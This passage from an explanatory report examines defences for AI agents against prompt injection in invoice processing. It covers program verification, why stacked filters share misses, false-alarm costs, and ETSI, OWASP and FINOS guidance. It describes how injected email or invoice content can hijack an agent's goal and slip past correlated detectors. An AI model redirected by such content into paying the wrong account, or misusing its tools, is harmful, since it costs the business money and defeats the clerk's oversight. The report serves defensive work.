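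CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks CaMeL's programs before they run. CaMeL applies its policies one tool call at a time, so it may process an invoice for several steps before a check shows that the payment lacks a required approval. CaMeLoT translates the program into a diagram of all the paths it could take and searches for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it describes the problem to the planning model, which can repair the program. Checking the whole program also allows rules about the whole task, such as requiring the agent to pay, reject or refer every invoice it opens. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes blocks a safe program.

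### How much a second filter adds

Rebuilding an agent takes far more work than adding another filter in front of it. If two filters each miss 20 per cent of attacks, it is tempting to multiply the rates and expect both to miss only 4 per cent. That is correct only if their errors are independent. The general formula is:

`missed by both = missed by the first × share of those the second also misses`

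| Share of the first filter's misses that the second also misses | Attacks missed by both |
|---|---|
| 20% (independent errors) | 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% |
| 50% | 0.20 × 0.50 = 10% |
| 100% (the same errors) | 0.20 × 1.00 = 20% |

Two filters may well miss the same attacks. Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard both build on DeBERTa, and filters often train on the same public datasets. An email that reads like routine business correspondence gives either filter little to detect. Red Hat raises a similar concern about a filter and the model it protects, asking why a trick that fools one would not fool the other.

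Results from Chen and colleagues show that a model checking the same web page in three formats can miss many of the same attacks in all three. GPT-OSS 20B missed about 26 per cent of attacks in its best format, and 12 per cent got past all three checks. If it had done equally well in the other two formats and its errors had been independent, only about 2 per cent would have got past all three. Two different detectors might share fewer misses, and a company can measure this by running both on the same attacks and counting those that neither flags.

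A second filter also adds false alarms. If each filter flags 1 per cent of harmless inputs, together they flag between 1 and 2 per cent, or about 100 to 200 a day in the accounts-payable example. The extra alerts would cost at most 500 dollars a day. If each missed attack costs 5,000 dollars, the second filter would pay for itself by catching one in 20 of the attacks the first one misses. This assumes the clerk can review up to twice as many alerts without becoming careless.

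A different kind of check is likely to add more protection. The payment software never reads the email, so wording that gets past the filter can't affect which account the software pays. If that check failed in one attack in 100, for reasons unrelated to the wording, only 0.2 per cent of attacks would get past both.

### What official guidance asks for

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, covers an AI system from design to disposal. It began as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. That December, ETSI adopted a European Standard with the same title and gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish it as a national standard. The specification divides its 13 principles into 72 more detailed ones that organisations can track.

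The ETSI standard's principles include designing for security, enabling human responsibility, testing the system and monitoring its behaviour. None is devoted to input filtering, which is one possible measure within a much larger programme. ETSI does name indirect prompt injection as a risk that distinguishes AI from traditional software, and it defines sanitisation as cleaning and validating data or inputs.

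According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the first risk on OWASP's 2026 list for agents is that malicious content changes an agent's goal. An input filter addresses this risk more directly than the others. The next two risks are the misuse of legitimate tools, sometimes because the agent has too many privileges, and the abuse of inherited access rights. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* shows that the list also includes the exploitation of people's trust in agents, which matters for any company that relies on a clerk's approval. The security company Aikido explains that OWASP's general answer is "least agency", meaning that an agent should have only the autonomy it needs for safe, limited tasks.

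FINOS gives the most specific advice on where to put a filter. In its guidance for the finance industry, it recommends checking users' messages, documents before an outside service processes them, the model's replies, and data passing between parts of a system with different levels of trust. It considers fixed patterns good enough to catch email addresses and known malicious code, and suggests using a language model as a judge for subtler attacks. However, it discusses prompt injection mainly under users' messages and treats the document check mainly as protection against leaks. A bank that followed only those two recommendations might screen its clerks' requests for prompt injection but not its suppliers' invoices, though the advice on data that crosses trust levels would cover the invoices.

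FINOS compares these filters to a web application firewall, which inspects traffic to a website for known attacks. Red Hat uses the same comparison to urge caution, because such firewalls help protect applications with flaws that developers can't properly fix, but don't replace a secure application. David C warns buyers about any product whose maker claims it can stop prompt injection. He adds that if a company can't tolerate the risk that remains after all these measures, a language model may be the wrong tool. The accounts department could leave its largest payments to staff and conventional software while the agent handles routine invoices.
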